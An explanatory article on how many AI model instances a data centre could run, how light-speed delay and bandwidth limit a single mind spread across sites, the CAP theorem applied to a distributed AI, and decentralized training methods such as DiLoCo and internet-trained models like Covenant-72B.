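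The model appears to use only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much memory, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to be accessible.

Each conversation also needs working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already read. By Epoch AI's figures, this takes about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens. At the same rate, an agent with 128,000 tokens of notes, files and past steps would need about 4.5 GB. Instances on the same rack can share one set of weights, but each needs its own working memory. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has 13,400 GB of memory, so it can hold one copy of Kimi K2.6's weights and the working memory for thousands of conversations.

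### How many instances could one site run?

These figures allow a rough estimate for Colossus 2, if its operators devoted the whole site to Kimi K2.6.

1. **Chips.** Epoch AI cites a SpaceX stock-market filing that describes 110,000 GB200 chips and, in two stages, 330,000 of the newer GB300. That makes 440,000. Cleanview puts the number higher, at roughly 550,000.
2. **Racks.** At 72 chips to a rack, 440,000 chips fill about 6,100 racks.
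3. **Output per rack.** Epoch estimates that the 48,000 racks of these two types sold worldwide by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of text. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens per request and 500 million with 128,000. Dividing by 48,000 gives the output of an average rack.
4. **Instances.** Epoch takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. Multiplying a rack's output by 6,100 and dividing by 35 gives the number of instances that could write at that speed simultaneously.

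| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second, per rack | Tokens written per second, whole site | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 420,000 | 2.5 billion | 73 million |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 760 million | 22 million |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 64 million | 1.8 million |

The 8,000-token row resembles ordinary chatbot use. Agents tend to need longer requests because each one includes a record of the agent's earlier steps. Epoch cites evidence that requests from programming agents average around 25,000 tokens, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. So for agents, a figure between 2 and 22 million is more relevant than 73 million.

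The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Epoch adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor that seems to have the same design. Before the adjustment, the calculation overestimated the measured output by a factor of five on average, and the fastest of the measured systems were much smaller than a full rack. Epoch's estimate of Colossus 2's computing power has also risen by about a third since it counted those 440,000 chips, which would raise every figure in the last column by the same proportion. Other models would give different results. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, in which case the same site could run fewer copies of it.

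An operator can also run fewer instances on a rack, which makes each one faster but more expensive. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models this as a trade-off between the cost per token and the speed at which each instance generates tokens, limited by arithmetic, memory, network capacity and delay.

Another million chips would mostly allow more instances to run, without making any one of them much faster. When Epoch fitted its calculation to the measured runs, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which would limit an instance that writes one token at a time to 200 tokens a second. Engineers can improve on this by having a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one step. At a given number of users, the best versions of this method roughly triple the writing speed.

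Scale therefore determines how many copies can run and, up to a point, how fast they work, but not whether they form one system. If 22 million instances were each planning a different family's holiday, they would have no common decision to make. By the same arithmetic, one rack could run about 3,600 agents with 25,000-token requests. If those agents split a job and exchanged results, they would come much closer to being one intelligence than the 22 million would, on less than a thousandth of the hardware.

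## How do distance and bandwidth limit a single mind?

The 3,600 agents on one rack can exchange results in a few millionths of a second, because their chips are at most a few metres apart. If the same chips were on different continents, each exchange would take tens of milliseconds. Most of that delay comes from the speed of light, so better engineering can't remove it.

### The shortest possible delay

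Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum but is slower in glass. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, puts the speed of signals in optical fibre at about 70 per cent of that. In round numbers this is 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The farthest point on the earth's surface is about 20,000 km away, so a message needs at least

20,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.1 seconds, or 100 milliseconds.

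A message and its reply take at least 200 milliseconds. In practice they take longer because cables go around continents and every router adds a small delay.

A processor running at one gigahertz makes a billion steps a second, so it makes 100 million steps in the tenth of a second the message takes to arrive. A signal in fibre travels only 20 centimetres during one step, so parts of a computer that are farther apart than that can't affect each other within a step. Sandberg points out that faster processing therefore requires a smaller system if every part is to respond to every other part in time.

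### Signals in the brain

A tenth of a second is much shorter for a brain. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) measured signals in 74 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 51, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains while doctors planned surgery. The researchers gave one spot a short electrical pulse and timed the response at others. In adults the response typically came after 20 to 30 milliseconds, and signals in the long bundles of fibres travelled at about 3 to 6 metres a second, roughly twice as fast as in children.

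Some fibres are much faster, because speed increases with thickness. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, examined fibres from three human brains under an electron microscope. Most were less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the thickest was about nine thousandths. A signal must travel at 30 metres a second to cross 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, and perhaps only the thickest fibres allow that speed. Fibres without an insulating sheath carry signals at less than 1 metre a second, so the same journey would take over 150 milliseconds.

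Signals take time to travel even the short distance between the two halves of the brain. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a meta-analysis of studies of people who had surgery to cut the fibres connecting the halves, cites estimates of about 10 to 20 milliseconds in healthy people, based on electrical recordings. Estimates based on reaction times are only 3 or 4 milliseconds, which some researchers consider too fast to be physically realistic.

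So a message to the other side of the world takes about four times as long as a signal between distant parts of an adult brain. The brain can tolerate its delays because its cells are slow too. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says these cells fire at most about 200 times a second. During a 25-millisecond delay, such a cell could fire at most five times, while the one-gigahertz processor could run 25 million steps.

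Making every long fibre fast would require an impossibly large brain, because fast fibres are thick. Liewald and colleagues suggest that a mixture of fast and slow fibres helps a brain recognise patterns in time, because signals sent at different moments can arrive at one cell together. This might help a listener tell a "b" from a "p".

### Size against speed

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), Sandberg expresses the trade-off as a ratio:

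S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps that a part of the system makes while it waits for a signal from the other end. Sandberg estimates about 1 for the human brain and about 3 for the internet, which makes them look remarkably similar. But the figure for the internet works only with a step of one millisecond, the same as he assumes for a nerve cell. He also assumes that signals in the brain travel at 100 metres a second, far faster than van Blooijs and colleagues measured. Changing these assumptions gives very different results:

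| System | Length | Signal speed | Time per step | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, Sandberg's figures | 10 cm | 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Brain, speed as measured in adults | 10 cm | 5 m/s | 1 millisecond | 20 |
| Internet, Sandberg's figures | 1,000 km | 300,000 km/s | 1 millisecond | 3 |
| Worldwide fibre, one-gigahertz processors | 20,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 1 nanosecond | 100 million |

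A worldwide system would be about as well connected, in this sense, as a brain if its parts worked at the pace of nerve cells, but millions of times less well connected if its processors ran at full speed.

Bostrom instead fixes the delay and asks how large the system could be. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds, a brain with the fastest nerve fibres, which carry signals at 120 metres a second, can have a volume of at most 0.11 cubic metres, equivalent to a ball about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could have a volume of 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, equivalent to a ball about 1,050 km across, which Bostrom compares to a dwarf planet. With the same delay limit, an electronic mind could therefore be far larger than a biological one, but it could not span the earth.

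Sandberg allows more time. A human mind acts as a whole over some hundreds of milliseconds, so he calculates that a software mind working at human speed could span up to 30,000 km before delays slowed it. He assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. In fibre the limit would be 20,000 km, just enough to reach the other side of the world.

A mind that runs ten times faster can be only a tenth as wide. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one. To that brain, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. By Sandberg's method, such a mind could be only 2 km across if its parts were joined by fibre, which is enough room for a large data-centre campus. If it sent a question to a computer on the other side of the world, the answer would seem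 to take 33 minutes to arrive.

One way around this is to do most of the work locally. Sandberg argues that people react quickly, although their brains as a whole are slow, because fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement. Slower, higher-level systems intervene only when necessary. People then believe they consciously started actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. Sandberg conjectures that more such levels would allow much larger minds without loss of unity at the top. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post on his blog, describes a hierarchy of parts that stay synchronized internally and communicate with one another on slower timescales.

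This also describes how a large company works, which is a problem for the claim that such a system would be a single mind. If the top level receives information from the lower levels only occasionally, it can set general aims but can't take part in most decisions. At some point it becomes more natural to speak of many minds with a common policy than of one large mind. Sandberg's argument shows that a slow, unified top level is physically possible, but not that the parts below it would keep following its aims.

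### The ladder of bandwidths

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, also falls with distance. The table's figure for the public internet comes from *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which found that connections between regions could be as slow as hundreds of megabytes a second. The other figures are round numbers for recent equipment. The last column shows how long each link would take to carry 500 GB, the size of Kimi K2.6's weights.

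| Link | Data per second | Time for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip to its own memory | 8,000 GB | 0.06 seconds |
| Chip to chip inside a rack, each way | 900 GB | 0.6 seconds |
| Chip to the rest of the data centre | 100 GB | 5 seconds |
| One channel on a private fibre between data centres | 100 GB, shared by the whole site | 5 seconds |
| Public internet between regions | 0.3 GB | 28 minutes |
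| Good home connection, sending | 0.0125 GB | 11 hours |

From top to bottom, bandwidth falls by a factor of 640,000. The private fibre has as much bandwidth as the link inside the data centre, but it may have to serve 100,000 chips, while that link serves one. A company with enough money can largely solve this problem by laying more fibres and sending dozens of channels down each. Home users' bandwidth has also grown by about 50 per cent a year, according to a rule of thumb that Sandberg cites. Money can do little to reduce delay, because signals in fibre already move at most of the speed of light.

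### How a model writes a token

Whether bandwidth or delay matters more to a spread-out model depends on what it has to send. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32 billion parameters arranged in 64 layers, which work one after another. It produces text as follows:

1. Software splits the user's text into tokens and looks up a list of 5,120 numbers for each.
2. The first layer changes each list, using its own weights and the lists for earlier tokens. It keeps some intermediate results in working memory, so it won't have to calculate them again.
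3. The changed lists pass to the second layer, then the third, and so on to the sixty-fourth.
4. From the final list for the last token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one.
5. The new token goes back to the first layer, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The tokens in the user's text can go through the layers together, because they are all already known. This stage is called prefill. The answer has to go through one token at a time, in a stage called decoding.

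Now suppose the first eight layers are in one city, the next eight in another, and so on. Each city keeps the weights and working memory for its own layers, so only the lists travel between cities. At two bytes per number, the list for one token is about 10 KB, which even the home connection in the table can send in less than a millisecond. Decoding therefore needs very little bandwidth, and the distance between the cities accounts for nearly all the waiting.

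Prefill needs more bandwidth, because a text of 8,000 tokens produces about 82 MB of lists at each boundary between cities. Sending them would take over six seconds on the home connection, but only about a quarter of a second on the public internet between data centres. This delay occurs mainly at the beginning, or when the user adds a long document.

Engineers can also split each layer's arithmetic among several chips, which usually have to combine their results twice per layer. A model with 64 layers would then need 128 exchanges for every token. At 40 milliseconds each, the exchanges alone would take more than five seconds per token. This method can make a model faster inside a rack, where exchanges take microseconds, but it is far too slow between continents.

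### Eight sites in a loop

Suppose that the eight cities form a loop, and a message takes 40 milliseconds from each to the next, roughly the time it takes to cross the Atlantic. Seven hops carry the list from the first city to the last, and an eighth carries the new token back to the start. The delay per token is

8 × 40 milliseconds = 320 milliseconds.

The model can thus write at most about three tokens a second (1 ÷ 0.32), even if the computing takes no time. That is about the pace of ordinary speech. An agent that needed to write 10,000 tokens for a task would take 53 minutes. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users accept, it would take less than five minutes.

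The total length of the loop limits the speed. Even with perfect cables and instant computing, a loop can be no longer than 5,700 km if it is to produce 35 tokens a second, and a loop round the equator could produce only five. Guessing several tokens ahead also helps, since the eight sites can check all the guesses in one trip round the loop. If this tripled the speed, as it does at best inside a data centre, the loop with 40-millisecond hops would produce about nine tokens a second.

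Serving many users makes much better use of the machines. If each site needs 5 milliseconds to compute its share of a token, a full trip takes 8 × 45, or 360, milliseconds. With only one conversation, each site is idle for 355 of them. With 72 conversations spaced 5 milliseconds apart, every site is always busy and the loop produces 200 tokens a second. But each conversation still gets only 2.8 tokens a second, because its next token can't start until its last one has gone all the way round.

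Spreading work across many machines suits a company that sells chatbot answers, because many users' requests are independent. It helps a single mind only with problems that can be divided. Sandberg gives adding a million numbers as an example of a problem that divides well. A million processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. His second example is predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another. A computer must work out each moment from the one before, so extra processors save little time. A long chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the last is more like the second problem. A worldwide model could explore thousands of such chains at once, but it could not finish any of them sooner.

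### Models that people have run over the internet

The best-known early system is Petals, from 2022 and 2023, in which volunteers host some layers of a large model on their own graphics cards. Their computers connect through a shared directory and pass the lists along, much as in the example. Petals could run BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and its developers reported a speed of about one token a second. Tong and colleagues argue that because Petals has no overall plan, the slowest participants often hold up everyone else.

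Their own system, Parallax, plans at two levels. It first decides which machine should hold which layers. A complete set of layers forms one copy of the model, and the machines that share it are its stages. Parallax chooses the number of copies, k, that gives the highest value of

k<sup>α</sup> ÷ (computing time + stages per copy × delay per hop)

where α determines how much an extra copy is worth compared with a faster answer. More copies serve more users at once, and fewer stages per copy mean fewer hops for each token. Tong and colleagues also keep each copy within one region at this stage, because sending a list between regions can take much longer than the computing does.

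Parallax then chooses a route for each request. Every one or two seconds, the machines publish how fast they are working and how long messages take between them. Parallax uses these measurements to find the fastest chain that includes every layer once and in order, combining stages from different copies if necessary.

Tong and colleagues tested this by running Qwen3-32B on seven consumer graphics cards in separate data centres, connected through the public internet with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. Parallax handled 1.58 times as many requests on average as HexGen, an earlier system that fixes its division of the work in advance. In the best case, it handled 3.6 times as many, or 0.40 requests a second instead of 0.11.

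The experiment shows that a useful model can run on scattered consumer hardware, but only under fairly easy conditions were tested. A delay of 10 milliseconds means the sites were at most 2,000 km apart. Qwen3-32B is also a small model by current standards, and at one byte per parameter it fits on two of the larger cards. Two 10-millisecond hops per token would allow at most 50 tokens a second, even if computing took no time. Tong and colleagues don't report tokens per second for a single user, and the response times they report, often under 100 milliseconds, are too short for complete answers.

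A larger model would do much worse on home computers. Kimi K2.6 needs at least 21 cards with 24 GB each. With 20 milliseconds between one home and the next, a trip round all of them would take 420 milliseconds, limiting the model to 2.4 tokens a second. All 21 cards would also have to be online at once. If each were online 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would be complete only 11 per cent of the time. Spare copies of the layers, as in Parallax, would solve this but would require more cards.

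(Training a model across distant machines is another matter, because the machines can work for longer between exchanges.)

### When the link breaks

If a cable fails or a router is badly configured, parts of a network may be unable to reach each other. Engineers call this a partition. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed what is now called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, and two other computer scientists proved a version of it in 2002. A system is consistent if all its parts give the same, up-to-date answer, and available if every working part keeps answering. The theorem states that no system can guarantee both during a partition.

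Suppose an AI system has a single budget of 2,000 euros and keeps a copy of its accounts in both Frankfurt and Sydney. The link between the two sites fails. One person then asks the Frankfurt site to spend 1,500 euros, and another asks the Sydney site to do the same. Each site's accounts show enough money. If both sites approve the request, the system overspends by 1,000 euros. If both refuse until the link is repaired, the accounts stay correct, but neither request is met in the meantime. If only Frankfurt has permission to spend, the accounts there stay correct, but Sydney can't meet any spending requests.

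Greater intelligence would not help, because the problem is missing information. The Sydney site has the same information whether or not Frankfurt has spent the money. It can't even determine whether Frankfurt has lost its connection or burned down.

Engineers can choose which loss to accept. In one common arrangement there are five sites, and only a group of at least three may change the accounts. If a partition leaves three sites on one side and two on the other, the three continue making changes while the two wait. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, so the system never makes contradictory decisions. But if the network breaks into groups of two, two and one, no group can change the accounts.

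Another arrangement divides the budget in advance, so that Frankfurt and Sydney may each spend up to 1,000 euros without coordinating. Both can then keep working during the partition without overspending, but neither can make a 1,500-euro purchase, even though the system has the money.

Engineers face the same choice when they train models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, applies Brewer's three terms to training and gives up strict agreement so that groups of chips can continue with slightly different weights when others fail. A central program later merges the results.

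### One memory and one will in many places

The theorem is about information that changes, so it limits a networked mind less than it may first appear to. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. A thousand instances with the same weights have the same general dispositions without exchanging messages, even during a partition. Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and expects it to avoid many of the quarrels that trouble human organisations.

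The copies can't share a record of recent events without exchanging messages. Bostrom suggests that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. If each copy wrote 35 four-byte tokens a second, together they would produce about 500 terabytes an hour. To receive all of it, each copy would need 140 GB a second, more than the link between an AI chip and the rest of its data centre can carry. Each copy would also have to read far more text in an hour than any current model can. In practice the copies would have to share short summaries or look things up in a common store, and somebody or something would have to decide what was worth keeping.

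During that hour the copies would know different things. For many purposes this hardly matters. If one copy learns that a railway line is closed, copies planning holidays in other places can carry on without knowing. It matters a great deal when the copies must commit jointly to one of several plans, because copies with the same goal can still choose differently if they have different evidence.

Even when every link works, a decision that requires a message to the other side of the world and a reply takes at least 200 milliseconds. A system that had to settle each such decision before starting the next could make at most five a second. That would be ample for choosing a strategy but far too slow for controlling each step of a computation. A worldwide mind would therefore have to leave nearly everything to its local parts and make only a few important decisions jointly.

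A network partition, whether accidental or deliberate, prevents sites from making joint decisions unless the system lets one side decide for all. If both sides carry on separately, their plans may diverge. Once reconnected, they can usually merge their records fairly easily, but reconciling their actions is harder. If Frankfurt has cancelled a contract for new computers and Sydney has promised those computers to a customer, both sites can discover the conflict when the link is restored, but they still have to decide how to resolve it.

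## Can one model be trained on machines scattered across the world?

A model spread over several continents generates text slowly, because each token has to pass through all the sites before the next one can start. Distance slows training less, because different sites can work on different text at the same time. If they compare results once an hour, a delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters. The main obstacle to training is the amount of data the sites have to exchange.

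### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training improves a model's weights in many small steps. In the usual method, data-parallel training, each step goes like this:

1. Many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, and each group takes a different share of a batch of text.
2. Each copy predicts every next token in its share. Software calculates the loss, a number that is lower when the model gave the correct tokens a higher probability.
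3. Each group works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The resulting list, the gradient, has one number for every weight.
4. The groups average their gradients, and all of them change their weights in the same way.

The copies stay identical, so together they act as one very large machine. But at every step they have to exchange a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, and no copy can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips in a data centre updating one another several times a second.

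Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across scattered machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one gradient would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps, so exchanging gradients at every step would alone take about 5,000 years.

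### Training apart, then averaging

Arthur Douillard and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, and many later methods build on it. The sites let their copies differ for a while and then bring them back together. As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* sets it out, a round has five stages:

1. All M sites start with the same shared weights, θ<sub>old</sub>.
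2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others. Site m ends up with the weights θ<sub>m</sub>.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones and sends the difference.
4. The sites, or a central program, average the differences:

   Δ = [(θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>M</sub>)] ÷ M

5. A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result:

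   θ<sub>new</sub> = OuterOpt(θ<sub>old</sub>, Δ)

The simplest outer optimiser would just subtract Δ, which makes the new weights the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, a running total b of past averages:

b<sub>new</sub> = μ b<sub>old</sub> + Δ

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η (Δ + μ b<sub>new</sub>)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, with an average of 0.06, so plain averaging would give 0.44. With DiLoCo's usual settings of μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, and b starting at zero, the weight moves by 0.7 × (0.06 + 0.9 × 0.06), or about 0.08, to 0.42. If the average difference is 0.06 again in the next round, the weight moves by about 0.11. The steps therefore grow when the sites keep moving the weight in the same direction.

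### How long the exchanges take

A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 GB. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 0.125 GB a second, so it needs 1,600 seconds to send the model one way. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the share of time that a site spends computing is

10H ÷ (10H + 1,600)

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|
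| 1 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 500 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

Sites that exchange data at every step have almost no time left for training, while sites that exchange it every 500 steps can train for about three-quarters of the time. These figures count the transfer in only one direction. If a site has to finish sending before it can start receiving, the figure for 500 steps falls to 61 per cent.

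The result also depends heavily on the length of a step. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with three clusters of chips, 100 billion parameters at four bytes each and steps of one second. Averaging in a ring requires sending 2 × (3 − 1) ÷ 3 times the size of the model, or 533 GB. At one gigabit a second this takes 71 minutes, but 500 steps take about 8 minutes, so the chips would be idle for nearly nine-tenths of the time. Buying more chips for each site would shorten the steps and increase the idle share.

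Sites can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method that divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the saving compared with sending everything at 32 bits is

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

Each site stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. In the 100-billion-parameter example, this method would reduce the sending time from 1,600 seconds to about 22. Even with an exchange every 30 steps, a site could then compute for 93 per cent of the time. But it would still have to download a similar amount from every other participant, so its total download would grow with the number of participants.

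Some methods compress the momentum instead. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 16 times less traffic than DiLoCo, though its language model had only three layers.

### Fragments and a central synchroniser

DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of H, but the traffic still comes in one burst, and the chips sit idle until it is over. In 2025 Douillard and colleagues published Streaming DiLoCo, which divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 500, a site in the 100-billion-parameter example would send 8.3 GB about every 21 steps. Sending each fragment takes 67 seconds, about seven steps, while the site keeps training. The updated fragment arrives slightly out of date, which does little harm if the delay is short.

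All the sites still have to keep pace with one another, so a slow or broken one holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which a Google team published in April 2026, removes this requirement. It divides the chips into "learners", each of which trains a full copy of the model, and adds a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due for an update, the process is as follows:

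1. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported how many steps and tokens they have completed.
2. It may wait a little longer, for a "grace window", if this won't delay anyone.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A missing learner gets a weight of zero.
4. It merges the versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives, and never stops to wait for it.

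The team showed why the grace window matters by training a small model with eight learners on two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the syncer often updated the weights from a single learner. Adding the grace window kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

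The design's main purpose is to survive hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. The team simulated how much of the time the chips would then spend on useful work:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner that stops for repairs | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic learner, which continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
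| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Nobody has run this on 2.4 million chips. The experiments used roughly a thousand real chips, and the team simulated the failures of a larger system by discarding part of the work. The largest model had 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text tasks, about the same as the 69.7 for ordinary elastic training.

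Learners can also join partway through training. Another experiment began with four learners and used sixteen for parts of the run, to imitate spare chips becoming available at night. Training time fell to 62 per cent of the original, compared with 80 per cent when ordinary training used the same extra chips. This method could therefore use scattered machines, which tend to come and go.

### A hundred billion parameters over a slow link

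Qi and colleagues tested the largest model in this line of work, a version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 107 billion parameters. Their system, DiLoCoX, divides the model's layers among chips, because the original DiLoCo required each chip to hold the whole model. It also compresses the differences and averages those from each round while the next round of training is under way. With one gigabit a second between machines, DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens a second, about 357 times as many as plain data-parallel training, which processed 10.4.

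The comparison mainly shows how badly the plain method does on a slow link. All 160 chips were on one emulated network, with software limiting bandwidth to one gigabit per second, so the test did not include the failures and uneven delays of the real internet. The run also lasted only 4,000 steps. Training on a trillion tokens, a modest amount for a model of this size, would take eight and a half years at 3,728 tokens a second.

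The final loss was 4.20 with Qi and colleagues' method and 3.90 with the plain one, though they call the drop in quality negligible. The gap of 0.30 means their model gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability, on a geometric average. Most of the gap came from compression. Turning it off lowered the loss to 4.02 but also cut the speed by more than two-thirds.

### Runs among volunteers and strangers

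Several companies have trained models over the real internet using other people's computers. The operations column below uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (× 10<sup>22</sup>) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 | Approved participants, with up to 14 machines and 112 H100 chips |
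| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 | Anyone; 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 steps between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, its machines computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so they spent 84 per cent of the time computing.

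Covenant-72B, whose participants weren't chosen in advance, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, with 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models had different training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. But the scores do show that a group of strangers can roughly match what a large company could do a few years earlier. More parameters don't guarantee a good result, though, as Consilience scored 24.2 on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

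Covenant-72B rewarded strangers for their contributions through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so someone could have tried to collect the reward for useless or copied work. To prevent this, a program called a validator tested whether each of a sample of contributions reduced the loss. Every participant had a share of the training text, and if a contribution helped less on that share than on other text, the validator gave it a negative score. The software also rescaled the contributions so that nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. Participation was lower than the organisers had planned, so they had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens.

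Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, comes closer than Covenant-72B to the popular picture of home computers working together. Covenant-72B's participants each trained a complete copy, so they needed data-centre hardware. In the Pluralis run, each machine held only one stage of the model, as in Parallax. *Agora* (2026), the company's account of the run, reports that it lasted 40 days and emphasises that no participant ever had the full weights. Anyone without a complete copy could use such a model only if people holding each of its stages cooperated, so it depends on its network, unlike a downloaded model.

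Stages suit large models because communication takes up a smaller share of the total as layers get wider. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the length of the lists passed between stages but roughly quadruples the computing. Epoch AI also reports that Pluralis compressed these lists up to 100-fold in earlier work.

Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, is easier to distribute. A model attempts many problems, software marks them, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. The machines that generate the attempts need only a fairly recent copy of the weights and can send back text. More than 800 machines helped train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way, and generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

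### The distance to the frontier

The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

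Epoch AI thinks that slow links probably won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet, but that these projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade because gathering enough computing power is difficult. It compares them with two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would add up to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, similar to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about 30 billion dollars, and an AI network of the same value could perform around 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

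The runs of 2026 so far give no reason to disagree. By the estimates in the table, neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B exceeded the range that Epoch AI had already counted, 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Some dangers don't depend on catching up, because a model well behind the frontier can still be useful to a criminal. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* observes that these projects limit what any regulation that relies on finding large data centres can achieve.

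### One company, several large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one large company across several distant clusters. The second is much more likely to produce a frontier model. Finding several gigawatts of electricity in one place is hard, which gives companies a reason to spread training across sites.

They also have much faster links. One channel on a private fibre can carry about 100 GB a second, so it could send the 200 GB of the earlier example in two seconds. With 10-second steps, the sites could exchange data after every step and still spend 83 per cent of the time computing. More channels would bring this close to 100 per cent. Exchanging data at every step would keep the sites' copies of the model identical, so such a company could avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality.

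Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an illustrative 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. If one organisation controls the sites and the fibre between them, the obstacles to a continent-wide training run are thus mostly money and electricity.

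### Copies that drift apart

When participants have slow links, their copies of the model drift apart somewhat, because each copy learns from different text between exchanges. Averaging several good sets of weights can produce a set worse than any of them, because changes that work well together in one copy may conflict with changes in another.

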